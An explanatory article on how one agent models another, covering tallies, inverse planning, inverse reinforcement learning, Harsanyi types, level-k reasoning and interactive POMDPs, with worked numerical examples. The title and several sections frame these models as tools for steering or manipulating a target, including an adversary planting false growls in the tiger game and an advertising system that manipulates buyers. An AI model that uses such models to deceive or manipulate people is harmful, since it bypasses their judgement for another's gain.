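# Predicting other agents from their goals and information, and using the prediction to manipulate them

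## What does it mean for one agent to model another?

Agent modelling means building a model of another decision-maker to predict what it will do. Poker players do it when they estimate how often an opponent bluffs, and teachers do it when they guess which misconception led to a pupil's wrong answer. Psychologists study the human version as theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. In computer science, the subject developed around chess and similar games, so many researchers still call it opponent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) also covers its use in dialogue systems, tutoring software, security systems and self-driving vehicles.

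The modeller is the agent that builds the model, and the target is the agent the model describes. A modeller that can predict what a target will do from what the target wants and has seen can usually also predict what the target would do if it saw something else or if the rewards changed. So a modeller that can predict a target's behaviour usually also knows how to change it, whether to help or harm the target.

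### Basic terms

An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a shopper or a chess program. The tiger game, the running example in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), illustrates most of the other terms. A player stands before two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Finding the prize earns 10 points, and meeting the tiger loses 100. The player can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the wrong side 15% of the time.

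The numbers 10, −100 and −1 are the player's *utilities*. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and under uncertainty the agent picks the action with the highest average score. A *belief* is a probability distribution over possible states of the world. Before hearing any growl, the player gives each door a 50% chance of hiding the tiger.

An agent can use *Bayes' rule* to revise a belief on new evidence. It multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing this evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After one growl from the left, the player compares 0.5 × 0.85 with 0.5 × 0.15 and becomes 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. A second growl from the left raises this to about 97%.

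A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a player who looks only one move ahead, the best policy is to listen until at least 90% sure and then open the other door. At 90%, the average payoff from opening is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as from listening. So this player will listen after one growl and open after two in a row from the same side. Anyone who knows the payoffs and has heard the same growls can predict the player's move.

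The remaining terms involve more than one agent. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the best outcome, given what it expects the other agent to do. For example, a driver who expects oncoming drivers to keep right does best by keeping right too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium because no driver gains by switching to the left alone.

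Game theorists have traditionally predicted behaviour by looking for such equilibria. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point to two gaps in that approach. There may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them (everyone driving on the left is also one). An equilibrium also doesn't specify what to do when someone isn't playing their part in it. If an oncoming driver has just come off the ferry from England and is drifting left out of habit, it helps to have a model of that driver.

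### A model as a function

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction of some property of that agent. The property can be the agent's next action, in which case the model assigns a probability P(a | H) to each action a after history H. It can also be a goal, a plan, or a class of behaviour such as "aggressive" or "defensive".

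A modeller can feed predicted actions into a planner, which searches for the best response to them, or use a predicted class to select a counter-strategy prepared beforehand. In chess programs, the standard method, minimax, plans against an opponent who never errs. Real opponents do err, and according to the survey, researchers realised that a program with knowledge of a particular player's limits could do better than minimax. A tutoring program can use the same kind of model to show players where their game is weak.

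The definition doesn't require the function to represent a mind. The function could be a table of counts, which is enough for many purposes.

### Extrapolating from behaviour

The classic example is fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951. The modeller counts the target's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next action, and plays the best response. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once. The modeller expects rock with probability 0.6. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper has an average payoff of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while rock and scissors have negative averages, so the modeller plays paper. Poupart (2026) teaches this method as part of a learning algorithm for several agents.

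A tally requires only observations, so the modeller doesn't need to know what the opponent wants. If both players in a finite two-player zero-sum game (one where each gains exactly what the other loses) use fictitious play, the frequencies of their moves converge to a Nash equilibrium. But an opponent who knows about the tally can exploit it by playing rock until the modeller settles on paper and then switching to scissors.

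A simple tally also misses patterns, such as a player who always follows a loss with rock. Keeping separate counts for different circumstances can capture these patterns, but the number of distributions to estimate grows quickly. If the counts depend on the last n observations and each observation can take m values, there are up to mⁿ distributions, so five observations with ten values each give up to 100,000. The modeller has to distinguish enough circumstances to capture what drives the behaviour, but few enough to have sufficient data for each.

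Neural networks avoid the giant table by learning a compressed version of it. In behaviour cloning, engineers train a network to copy the actions in a record of past behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as data-intensive and brittle, because the network tends to overfit the settings in its training data.

All of these models are weakest when something new happens. Someone who has watched a colleague take the 8:10 train on two hundred mornings can confidently predict the next ordinary morning, but those observations don't show what the colleague would do during a rail strike.

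### Attributing goals and information

To predict what the colleague will do during the strike, the modeller needs to know whether she has heard about it and what she wants. If she has not heard, she will walk to the station as usual, however badly she needs to be at work by nine. If she has, she will drive in if she has a meeting that she cares about, and stay at home if she hates driving more than she minds missing a day at the office. The modeller can't tell from her goals alone whether she will go to the station or drive, or from her information alone whether she will drive or stay at home. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013) makes the general point that decisions depend on beliefs and preferences, so a forecaster has to reason about both.

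Modelling another agent can also help the modeller learn about the world, because the agent often observes things the modeller cannot, and its actions are evidence about them. In one example, Iraq may have tested an anthrax vaccine whose effectiveness the United States has never properly measured. If Iraq then buys anthrax, the purchase is evidence about whether the vaccine works.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call models of this sort *intentional* because they ascribe beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the target, and they call tallies and simple automata *subintentional*. An intentional model can cover situations that nobody has yet observed, but it needs a list of goals and beliefs the target might have, a way to narrow the list using the target's actions, and an assumption about how goals and beliefs lead to action. The usual assumption is that the target chooses rationally, which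 people violate when they act from habit or make mistakes. An intentional model can also require a lot of computation, because the modeller has to solve the target's decision problem once for every candidate on the list.

People may not always reason this way about each other. Jha and colleagues point out that when a pedestrian steps into a crosswalk, a driver doesn't need to infer the pedestrian's destination, because everybody knows the script for crossing a road. Their program, ROTE, models targets as following such scripts. It uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the observed moves, weights each one by how well it fits using Bayes' rule, and combines the weighted programs to predict the next move.

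In a test of ROTE on human behaviour, ten participants acted out ten routines in a simple grid world, such as patrolling or gathering coloured blocks. Another 25 people then tried to predict the moves. ROTE predicted the next move about as accurately as those 25 people. It also beat behaviour cloning and a rival program that infers goals and beliefs.

Scripts did well here, but the test favored them. The participants performed routines that the researchers had written, and the competing method, which inferred goals, used small language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. Humans still predicted clearly better on some tasks, including the plainly goal-directed one of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a more realistic household simulation, where the agents could see only part of their surroundings, modeling them with rigid scripts made the predictions worse. Scripts seem to work for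 routine behavior, while goals and beliefs seem to matter more as behavior becomes less routine.

The same ambiguity applies to the modeller. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is reasoning about another's mind or giving a learned response. A driver who slows down when a ball rolls into the road may be thinking about what a child wants, or may just have learned to brake when a ball appears.

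The kind of model matters a lot if the modeller hopes to change the target's choice. Counts can help if they record how the target reacted to the modeller's own past moves, as some methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey do. But they only cover moves the modeller has already tried. A model of the colleague's goals and information lets her neighbour predict the effect of a text message about the strike before sending it.

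### The type

The economist John Harsanyi gave this pairing of goals and information its standard form. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considers two competing firms. Neither knows the other's costs and finances precisely, and neither is sure how much the other knows about its own. The right price for the first firm depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

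Harsanyi replaced the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs with an imagined lottery before the game begins. The lottery draws each firm from a population of possible firms, each with its own *type*, written as a vector c = (a, b). Here a contains the facts that determine the firm's payoffs, and b contains the facts that determine its beliefs about the others. Each firm sees its own type but not its rival's, and both know the odds of the lottery. Each firm can then use a single probability distribution over types to look for a best response to the mixture of rivals it may face.

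This device assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Harsanyi planned to extend it to players whose beliefs do not meet this assumption. Milch and Koller make a similar assumption and concede that it is open to dispute.

Other researchers define a type more broadly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include the actions available to the agent and the quality of its senses, so in the tiger game the player's type includes how well it hears as well as its payoffs and beliefs. Albrecht and Stone use the word for any complete specification of behaviour, even a black box with no goals inside. The narrow sense, an agent's goals and beliefs insofar as they determine its choices, is the useful one for questions of influence because it separates the two things an influencer might target.

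Whichever sense of "type" is in use, a modeller typically starts from a list of possible types and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. If the target's true type is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to one over the wrong candidates, so the modeller can become very confident in a bad model and can't detect the error from the probabilities alone.

### One model, several uses

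Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume in their framework that no agent can directly change another's internal state. An agent's beliefs change only when it observes something. A modeller who wants the target, the agent being modelled, to choose differently therefore has to change what the target observes or change the results of the target's actions.

Helpers and adversaries work under the same constraint and can use the same calculation. Suppose the tiger in the tiger game is behind the left door. A helper who knows that the player has heard one growl from the left can work out that one more true report will lead the player to open the safe door. An adversary can work out that playing two recorded growls from the right at the start will lead the player to open the tiger's door.

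A modeller can also profit without changing the target's mind. A taxi driver who expects commuters not to have heard about a strike can profit just by waiting outside the station. As early as 1967, the plan of a paper by Harsanyi included a worked example of how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

*Steering* is a neutral word for using a model of a target to change the target's behaviour. The commuting colleague can illustrate its main forms. *Persuasion* is changing a mind by giving information or reasons that the target can inspect, as when a neighbour sends her the rail company's strike notice. *Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief in order to gain from it, as when a rival for promotion invents a strike to keep her away from a meeting. *Manipulation* is steering that bypasses the target's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A plausible case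 is a rival who says nothing false but exploits her dread of being late, so that she rushes out before checking the timetable.

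## How can an agent infer what another wants and what it knows?

A modeller can't observe a target's goals or beliefs, so it has to work out which ones would have made the target's actions sensible. Psychologists and computer scientists call this *inverse planning*, because it reasons backwards from actions, using a model of how goals lead to them.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

The modeller first needs the forward model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for an agent whose goal is known. The most common rule is

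P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action, given the goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The modeller computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the target picks the better action. At β = 0 the target chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action almost every time. In between, it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Researchers call this rule *softmax*, or noisy rationality.

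Suppose a walker stands on a straight path with goal A at one end and goal B at the other, and each step takes 1 unit of effort. For a walker who wants A, a step towards A leaves one step fewer to walk and a step towards B leaves one more, so stepping towards A saves 2 units of effort compared with stepping towards B. With β = 1, this walker steps towards A with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. A walker who wants B steps towards A with probability 0.12.

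The modeller can then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal. If it starts with equal odds on the two goals and sees one step towards A, it compares 0.5 × 0.88 with 0.5 × 0.12 and gets a probability of 0.88 that the goal is A. A second step towards A raises this to 0.98. Averaging the forecasts for both goals then gives a probability of 0.87 that the third step will also be towards A.

The answer depends heavily on β. With β = 0.25, a walker who wants A steps towards A only 62% of the time, and two steps towards A raise the probability of A to just 0.73. It would take eight such steps to reach 0.98. A modeller that thinks its target is more careful than it is will therefore become confident too early. (It will also go wrong if the target is putting on a show for the modeller, which this calculation assumes it isn't.)

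People seem to make similar inferences, at least in simple settings. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed participants animated agents moving through small mazes. Their model assigned a penalty of 1 to a straight step or a pause and √2 to a diagonal step, with no further penalties once the agent reached its goal. Some participants judged the goal while the agent was still moving, some judged it in retrospect, and some predicted the agent's next moves. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way.

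The experiments also compared different ideas of what a goal can be. The paper opens with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. A modeller that allows only one fixed destination has to treat the turn as a mistake. Baker and colleagues therefore tested versions of the model in which goals could change or include stops along the way, and found that people are flexible about which kind of goal they attribute. They concede that outside a maze, which has only a few places to go, the modeller needs a lot of prior knowledge about what people want and may have to search a very large space of possible goals.

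### From a list of goals to a reward function

Most targets have several goals and trade them off, such as time against money, so a modeller that wants to predict them has to know how much of one they will give up for another. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a whole reward function, which assigns a number to every situation or action, from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and looks for behaviour that gets as much reward as possible.

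Suppose a driver pays a £3 toll on Monday to save 20 minutes and refuses the same toll on Tuesday, when it would save her only 5. If she chooses perfectly, 20 minutes are worth at least £3 to her and 5 minutes are worth at most £3. From these two choices, we can infer only that she values her time at between 15p and 60p a minute.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, faced this kind of ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so a modeller can't accept just any reward function that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the early solution as choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. One version of this rule would value the driver's time at 24p a minute,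 because at that value each of her choices beats the alternative by £1.80, and at any other value one of the margins is smaller.

The Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning keeps every candidate reward function and gives each a prior probability. It then uses a rule such as softmax to calculate how probable the observed choices are under each candidate, and updates the probabilities. With β = 1 per pound, a driver who values her time at 30p a minute would make this pair of choices with probability 0.78, and a driver who values it at 5p would do so with probability 0.11. The choices therefore multiply the odds of 30p over 5p by about seven, but 5p remains possible because Monday's choice may have been a slip. This is inverse planning with a longer list of candidates, and the two names mostly reflect the researchers' fields.

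Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than the behaviour it leads to. For example, knowing that the driver values her time at 30p a minute is enough to predict whether she will pay a £5 toll on a road she has never driven.

### Adding what the target knows

So far the targets have known everything relevant to their choices. To drop that assumption, the modeller has to infer beliefs as well.

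An agent can sometimes infer what a target believes from what the target has seen. In Milch and Koller's model of Iraq and the anthrax vaccine, Iraq observes five things before deciding whether to attack, but only two affect what it expects about American casualties. These are whether the vaccine works and whether Iraq's own missile is ready. Anyone who knows those two facts can calculate that Iraq will be at least 80% sure of medium or high casualties only if the vaccine fails and the missile is ready. A modeller who isn't sure whether Iraq tested the vaccine can add that to the model as another unknown.

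More often the modeller has to infer what an agent wants and what it knows at the same time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a story about food trucks. A hungry student leaves his office. Three trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

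Sixteen participants watched this as an animation. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. So they attributed to him a false belief and a desire for something that never appeared on the screen.

The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying four probabilities:

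P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | what he sees, earlier belief) × P(what he sees | situation) × P(earlier belief, desires, situation)

The first factor is the softmax rule again, with a small penalty for every step. In the second, the student updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and in the third, he sees whatever is in his line of sight. The last factor is the prior. The student is unlikely to walk past the Korean truck unless he hopes for something better, and turning back at the Lebanese truck shows that he was hoping for a different one. The inference also works when the observer can't see the far spot. If the student goes round the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one.

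To find out which parts of the model mattered, Baker and colleagues compared it with three simpler ones. In one, the student always knew where the trucks were, so the model couldn't represent a trip to look for a truck that wasn't there. In another, walking took no effort, so there was no reason to infer anything from a detour. The third left out mental states and converted the direction of movement into ratings, using 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. They report that the full model matched participants' judgements accurately in both experiments and that the comparisons showed what each component contributed.

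The match is with other people's opinions about the student, a triangle on a screen with no actual beliefs to check against. The researchers also chose β to fit those opinions. So the experiments are good evidence about how people attribute beliefs and desires, but they can't show how often those attributions are right.

### Targets who are mistaken or inconsistent

Many human errors are systematic, but softmax treats errors as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. If a model treats each cigarette as an independent choice, it will assign a higher probability to her wanting to smoke with every packet she finishes. The paper observes that such a model could predict her behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

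They put the errors into the forward model by using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 to her now. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but changes her mind when day 30 arrives. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this change, while a *naive* one doesn't.

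In the team's small grid-like town, naive Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating doughnuts. This is a poor plan whatever her preferences, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Sophisticated Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts and reaches the café.

Given a route, the program calculates a joint probability for everything that might explain it: what the agent likes, which places she believes are open, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how noisy her choices are. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's route is shut. She may have wanted noodles and not known it was shut. The program has to consider her taste and her belief together, because a strong liking for noodles helps to explain the route only if she thought the shop was open.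 If she knew it was shut, the route is equally likely however much she likes noodles, so it provides no evidence about her taste for them.

The researchers then asked people to explain the same routes:

- In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen earlier trips suggesting that she preferred the vegetarian café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
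- In the second, 31 participants explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without that background. The program and the participants agreed on the three likeliest kinds of explanation for each route, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of inconsistency.
- In the third, 50 participants saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and vegetarian food once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the vegetarian café, and 54% of the participants agreed.

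The last result is weak evidence, because the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split. Still, counting meals would have suggested doughnuts, and about half the participants didn't go by the count. Evans and colleagues treat human judgement as a provisional standard, and list finding a better one as a priority.

The second experiment is perhaps the most informative. Without background knowledge, people gave different explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. Some said she didn't know about the nearer branch, others said she preferred the farther one, and the route is consistent with both.

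### Different minds, same behaviour

The food-truck student shows why the ambiguity is hard to remove. Let p be the probability he gives to finding the Mexican truck, and g how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one. Ignoring the Lebanese truck, the detour is worth making if p × g is greater than the enjoyment he expects to lose by walking further. If that loss is 2, he might be 80% sure of finding the truck and prefer Mexican food by just over 2.5, or he might be 20% sure and prefer it by just over 10. An observer who sees him make the detour can infer a lower limit for p × g but little about p or g separately, and needs a prior over his beliefs and preferences to judge which combination is more likely.

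The same action can even fit opposite goals if the agent's beliefs differ too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. This would make sense if she wants Bob's money and believes, going by the odds, that he doesn't have the tens. It would also make sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and has concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

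Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. More varied evidence can remove other ambiguity. Watching the driver face more tolls at different prices would narrow the range of values they might place on their time. Earlier work has shown that a modeller who could watch a perfectly rational agent in every kind of environment could determine its rewards, except for these harmless differences.

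Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a worse ambiguity remains once the target may be irrational. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observed policy is then p(R). Even a modeller that knows the policy perfectly, in every situation, can't recover R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. A more natural example is someone who loses every game of chess, who may be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose.

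Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main claim is that this doesn't work here. It measures the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. Three absurd pairs then turn out to be almost as simple as possible:

- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything
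- a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward, with the rewards from the previous pair made negative

One can write all of these down by copying the policy and adding a line or two. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in a reasonable explanation also adds almost nothing to its complexity. So by this measure, the explanation that a woman wants to be healthy but has ordinary weaknesses is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to be ill and pursues illness incompetently.

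The argument also depends on the reasonable explanation being more complex than the absurd ones, and the case for this is less formal. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one well-known experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been larger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour itself also doesn't settle which choices count as biased. People disagree about this between and within cultures, and sometimes change their own minds.

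Critics have replied that this shows only that the reasonable explanation is complex. The argument needs it to be more complex than the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. That program will also be complicated, and it might work by computing what the person wants and applying her biases. If it does, the reasonable explanation is the simplest, and the absurd ones are a few lines longer because they have to include that program.

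They also say that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody believes. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and an equally absurd combination would be that there was nothing at first and that it is a law that everything then happened exactly as it did.

Defenders of the argument answer that physicists are trying to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, and that enough data would settle which theory predicts them best. Dividing a person's behaviour into wishes and mistakes is a further step, which remains even when the predictions are perfect. They add that a reasonable explanation also contains information about how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. Including this information makes the program longer unless some short procedure can extract it from behaviour alone, and nobody has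 found one.

The claim that the reasonable explanation is far from the simplest is a conjecture, and so is the critics' alternative. The first result is the one that matters to most modellers, and it doesn't depend on that claim. Without some assumption about how the target plans, behaviour alone can't narrow down what the target wants. The methods described above all make such an assumption. Softmax excludes planners that work against their own goals, and a short list of candidate goals excludes rewards for following a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational.

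### When the wrong explanation matters

A modeller can predict someone's behaviour accurately for years with the wrong explanation for it. Suppose a woman walks past café A every lunchtime and eats at café B. She may prefer B, or she may prefer A but think it is shut because it was closed for repairs when she last looked.

Let β = 1. In the first explanation, lunch at B is worth 3 more to her than lunch at A. In the second, lunch at A would be worth 3 more than lunch at B, but she expects A to be locked, and finding a locked door is worth 3 less than lunch at B. Both explanations give a probability of 0.95 that she will walk past A. Each day she does, the modeller multiplies the weight of both by 0.95, so a modeller that began with odds of 50:50 still has them after two hundred lunches. It also predicts with 95% confidence that she will walk past A tomorrow, and it is nearly always right.

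Then the owner of A puts up a large sign saying the café is open, and she reads and believes it. If she prefers B, she'll walk past with probability 0.95, as before. If she prefers A, she'll go in with probability 0.95. A modeller that kept both explanations now gives her an even chance of going in, while one that settled on "prefers B" gives her a 5% chance. The second modeller couldn't have discovered this problem from its long record of successful forecasts.

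The mistake also leads to the wrong intervention. An owner who is sure that she prefers B won't put up a sign, and may instead send her a leaflet offering a discount large enough to overcome that preference. If she actually prefers A, the leaflet will work, but only because it tells her that A is open. The owner will have paid for an unnecessary discount and will take her visit as evidence that she cares about price. If she walks past A from habit, without looking up, neither the sign nor the discount will have any effect.

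So a modeller can still forecast what a target will do after misjudging how much of its behaviour comes from goals and how much from beliefs, as long as the target's options and information stay much the same. But a modeller that wants to steer the target has to change those options or that information, so it needs to know which explanation is true, or at least which ones are still possible.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, formalize this as a theorem. They consider an observer who watches an agent in one environment and sees how well each of its decisions turns out. The agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and its expectations about its own decisions are correct in that environment. They ask what the agent will do after someone intervenes to change the environment.

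The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed patients, treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40% of the time, so the AI should prefer treatment 1. Suppose a second drug now fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. The AI might have either of two internal models, both of which agree with everything observed so far. In one, treatment 1 would now succeed in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

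Behaviour still provides some evidence. About 40% of the observed patients had the new blood pressure anyway, and the observer knows what the AI expects for them. For the rest, the observer can assume the worst about one treatment and the best about the other. If the first treatment still has the higher expected success, the AI won't choose the second. In this example, the difference in expected success between treatment 1 and treatment 0 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. This is narrower than the full range of −1 to 1, but the AI could still choose either treatment.

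If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, the same calculation might have settled the matter. Suppose that 80% of all patients had that blood pressure and recovered under treatment 1, and that 30% had it and recovered under treatment 0. Even if the remaining 10% all failed to recover under treatment 1 and all recovered under treatment 0, treatment 1 would still have the higher recovery rate, 80% against 40%. Bellot and colleagues prove that this worst-case test is exact for interventions that fix a variable. Whenever a decision fails the test, there are two internal models that fit all the observations but disagree about that decision.

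An observer can get tighter limits by watching the agent in several environments, including some where people have already intervened on related variables. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed and nothing specifies how, no amount of earlier behaviour can rule out any choice, because the agent's guess about the change could be almost anything.

The theorem assumes that the AI's expectations are exactly right. If they are only approximately right, the lower limit for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55 in one version of the example. The observer also mostly sees what the agent is trying to achieve. If the AI is instead pursuing something that tends to accompany recovery, the limits also widen, and if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the limits disappear. So the results are mainly about inferring beliefs when goals are known.

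They do suggest that goals are easier to identify when the modeller sees the target choose in circumstances where its information isn't in doubt. If the woman once held the door of café A open for a customer and then walked on to B, the second explanation becomes less likely, without anyone having to put up a sign. Alice's motives at the poker table would also become clearer if the modeller could watch her play a hand after she had seen Bob's cards. If the target is a computer program, the modeller may also be able to read its code. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions of Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour, and the code shows which one is trying to win money. This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and it wouldn't work on a human brain, which has no labels.

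More observation can separate goals from beliefs in this way, but it can't by itself separate goals from irrationality. The complete policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already includes the target's response to every sign, discount and trick. A modeller with this policy could steer the target without knowing what the target wanted, but it would need to know that to tell whether the target was better off. The paper gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that the people really like the products. The system could correctly predict how many people the next advert will persuade even if it is wrong about whether they wanted what they bought.

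## What happens when the modelled agent reasons about the modeller?

Inverse planning assumes that the target acts as it would if nobody were watching. But a buyer in a carpet shop knows that the seller is watching her, so she may spend ten minutes admiring a rug she doesn't want. The seller may suspect this, and she may expect him to suspect it. To predict a target like this, a modeller has to include the target's model of the modeller.

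### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of about 50, so she should guess 33. If she expects the others to have worked this out, she should guess 22, and if she expects them to have worked that out too, she should guess 15. Each further step multiplies the guess by two-thirds, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

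*Level-k* models classify players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, and a player at any higher level plays the best response to others who are all exactly one level below. In *cognitive hierarchy* models, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, a player can expect a mixture of all the lower levels. For example, a player who thinks that half of the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42, and guesses 28. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games.

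Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round the average guess was 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would produce, and at most 10% reflected three or more steps. The best guess would have been about 25, so a guess of 0, the equilibrium, would have lost.

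The groups then played three more rounds, seeing the results each time, and their guesses fell. To check whether players were learning to reason more deeply, Nagel counted the steps again, starting from the previous round's average instead of 50. The share of players at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, but two steps remained the most common depth in each of these rounds. A simpler rule fitted about 73% of the changes: players who had aimed too high, relative to the previous average, aimed lower next time, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher.

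A player who guesses 33 may be able to follow every step of the reasoning but doubt that others will. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, tried to separate ability from doubt with a logic puzzle that controlled for participants' beliefs about how rational the others were. Participants managed two to three steps on average, more than earlier studies of the same puzzle had suggested. So a modeller has to estimate both how far the target can reason and how far it expects others to reason.

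### Beliefs about beliefs

In a longer interaction, the agents also learn about each other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the *interactive POMDP* for this case. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world, like the player in the tiger game. In the interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about the other agent's type, which includes that agent's own beliefs.

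Agents' beliefs about one another can be built from the bottom up. A depth-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. A depth-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about depth-0 types. In general, an agent of depth k has beliefs about types up to depth k − 1.

In their two-player tiger game, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. Each player hears growls as before, and also hears creaks that reveal the other player's move with 90% accuracy. Call the players i and j. After each round, player i updates its joint belief about the state of the world, s, and the type of the other player, θ:

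new belief(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ old belief(s, θ) × P(aⱼ | θ) × P(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) × P(θ′ | θ, aⱼ, oⱼ)

Here a stands for an action and o for what a player then observes. The sum Σ covers everything i can't see: the earlier state, j's earlier type, j's action and j's observation.

The formula starts with i's old belief. The next three factors are the probability of j's action given its type, the probability of the resulting world state given both actions, and the probability of i's observation. For the remaining two factors, i has to imagine what j observed and how j would have revised its beliefs in response. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes the resulting recursion, in which i's update requires j's update, which requires i's, and so on down to depth 0, where the update is an ordinary single-agent one.

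Suppose both players start at 50:50 and listen, and i hears a growl from the left. Player i is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. It doesn't know what j heard, but the chance that j also heard a growl from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%. So i believes there is a 74.5% chance that j is fairly sure the tiger is on the left, and a 25.5% chance that j is fairly sure it is on the right.

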